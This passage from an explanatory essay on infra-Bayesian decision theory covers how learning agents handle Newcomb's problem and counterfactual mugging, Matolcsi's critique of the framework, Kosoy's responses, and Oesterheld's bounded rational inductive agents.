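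How much these results help with predictors depends on what counts as a decision. If a decision is an action, the credal set for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem must include both a full box and an empty one, since this framework has no way to rule out a false prediction. The agent then learns to take both boxes, and its regret is low. If a decision is a plan for the whole round, the set can contain only the outcome of a correct prediction, and the agent learns to take one box or to pay the mugger. But this treats every plan as a separate option, so the agent learns quickly only if the hypotheses relate the results of different plans.

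The 2025 work also covers a form of reinforcement learning, but there the agent can see the state of the world. In Gelb's models, the predicted policy is a part of the state that the agent never sees. Kosoy had earlier written that counterfactual mugging requires hypotheses with hidden states, and that an algorithm with a good regret bound for them very likely exists, though nobody had proposed one. The 2024 and 2025 results don't provide one, and neither does the working agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026. They describe their regret bounds as still linear, which means the average regret per round need not shrink.

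### Matolcsi's criticism

In early 2023, after about three months of study, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He was more favourable about predictor problems than almost any other topic. He thought the framework was well equipped for them and that its failure on transparent boxes was minor and could be fixed with a little randomness. The calculations for noisy predictors suggest that he was too generous, since the bounded rule may need an extremely long game when errors are rare.

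His main complaint was that the theory had many definitions and few results. He had expected the mathematics to solve most of the problems that its introductions describe, but he found hardly any useful property that researchers had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and couldn't prove for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, which considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. He added that the theory doesn't solve the problem of traps or reduce the enormous amount of experience that an agent with a very broad prior needs. He advised newcomers to try developing their own framework before studying this one. He didn't blame Kosoy, whose output he called impressive for a project that only two people had worked on for a few years.

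His technical companion post calls the general guarantees "pretty weak". Low regret restricts what an agent does when things go as badly as its hypothesis allows, but may not restrict it when things go better. Matolcsi's example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and that expects Murphy to make everything else as bad as possible. If the rain stops one day and the agent finds a coin, none of its hypotheses explains why Murphy would allow this. Its behaviour on such a day therefore hardly affects its regret, and it may touch the stove.

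A richer set of hypotheses reduces the problem. Suppose good things happen only in rounds whose number is divisible by a square greater than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12. An agent may have no hypothesis that describes this pattern exactly, but may have one in which Murphy must allow something good in every fourth and every ninth round. Under that hypothesis, Murphy can make about 66.7 per cent of rounds bad. The true pattern makes about 60.8 per cent bad, so Murphy would give up little by producing it, and would do so if it tricked the agent into a serious mistake every round. An agent with low regret on this hypothesis must therefore behave sensibly on the true pattern. Matolcsi considers this a real improvement on classical theory, but doubts that anyone can say which hypotheses would be enough in practice.

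Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that scientists who mixed chemicals may once have looked equally foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that the weather shouldn't make it disregard what it had learned. Kosoy then agreed that low regret doesn't rule the behaviour out, though she thought a natural algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless it had a plausible hypothesis on which touching it helps. She proposed the stricter requirement that the agent's policy remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis, but soon found a flaw in her first version.

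The stove has the same structure as the full-box variant, in which the worst-case rule is indifferent about what to do with a full box because Murphy never shows one. In both cases, what the agent would do after a pleasant surprise doesn't affect its worst case. Noise helps because it forces Murphy to allow the surprise occasionally.

This exchange exposed a conflict between two things a learning theory might try to guarantee: that an agent eventually stops taking dominated actions, and that it one-boxes on Newcomb's problem. Dominated actions do worse than some alternative whatever the environment does, so the first guarantee seems reasonable, but one-boxing is dominated on the causal description of the problem. Kosoy thought that randomisation hidden from Murphy might enforce the first guarantee, but that the theory would then lose its ability to represent predictors. She concluded that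 perhaps nobody should require sufficiently advanced agents to avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent may never be entitled to believe that the stove always burns, since touching it might help in some way the agent hasn't yet discovered.

Matolcsi's most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension that Kosoy expects to let an agent succeed in the repeated full-box problem. Utility functions in physicalism can't give any computation a negative value. A physicalist agent offered an ice cream in return for creating a hell full of suffering people would therefore accept, because the ice cream has positive value and the suffering can't count below zero. Kosoy recognises the problem. According to Matolcsi, her best answer is that a finite universe has limited room, so a hell would take up space that could hold something better.

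### Agents that test promises

Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, has developed a different theory of learning with Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Their bounded rational inductive agents, described in 2023, don't need a model of the environment. A hypothesis is a procedure that gives a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision problem. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis whose promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate, and may reject one only if the actual rewards fall short of those promised. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average.

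In repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent might test two hypotheses, one recommending a single box with a predicted payoff of $1 million and the other recommending both boxes with a predicted payoff of $1,001,000. If the predictor foresees the tests, following the second hypothesis yields only $1,000 each time, and the agent stops trusting it. Following the first yields the predicted $1 million, so the agent learns to one-box. It can learn this without Murphy, a contradiction rule or an explanation of why the box is full.

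This approach does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world, a requirement that also led Kosoy to leave Bayesian theory. It is closer to evidential theory in what it learns, because the agent judges an option by the rewards it has received after choosing it. If the agent faces the mugger only after the coin has landed heads, a promise of $0 for refusing comes true and any promise of more than −$100 for paying fails. The agent therefore refuses, as a value-based learner does, unless its options are plans that it adopts before the toss. The infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage here because its offset retains the value of the tails branch even when it decides after seeing heads.

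### From many rounds to one

Convergence in repeated play does not restrict what an agent does in any particular round, because the weight of each round tends to zero as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.999999, the first thousand rounds carry about 0.1 per cent of the total weight. An agent could take both boxes in those thousand rounds, take only one box in every later round, and still meet the definition of learning Newcomb's problem.

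Kosoy doesn't require the same problem to repeat. An agent might gather enough evidence from many different situations to be confident about how predictors behave, and then face a new problem only once. It would choose by applying the infra-Bayesian rule to what it had learned. That works for Newcomb's problem, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma across a coin toss, the rule defects in a single round even when the hypothesis is right.

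A single encounter within a longer life can come out differently, because a contradiction deletes the losses from that whole life. In the version that pays $6 for mutual cooperation and $7 for the best outcome, suppose the agent expects its other affairs to fall short of the best possible result by a total of S dollars. If the prediction is correct, a cooperator's total shortfall is S + 1. If it is false, the shortfall is S + 7 half the time and a contradiction deletes it the other half, for an average of (S + 7)/2. Murphy therefore gains by mispredicting only if S is below 5. As a result, an agent that expects a large enough shortfall elsewhere cooperates, while one that expects everything else to go perfectly defects in the same dilemma. This dependence is strange, and it comes from how the rule treats contradictions rather than from anything the agent has learned about the predictor.

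Repeated play doesn't settle the philosophical dispute either, because each side can point to an experiment that supports it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that varies its actions while its policy stays the same finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, while one that varies its policy finds that one-boxing policies earn up to twice as much. Both findings are correct, and a causal theorist can accept them and still disagree with the one-boxer about which comparison an agent should make when the boxes are already in front of it.

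The gap is wider in counterfactual mugging. Over many rounds, paying is profitable by anyone's standards. But if the agent is certain that this mugger is the last, earlier profits from paying are no argument against someone who refuses because the coin has already landed heads.
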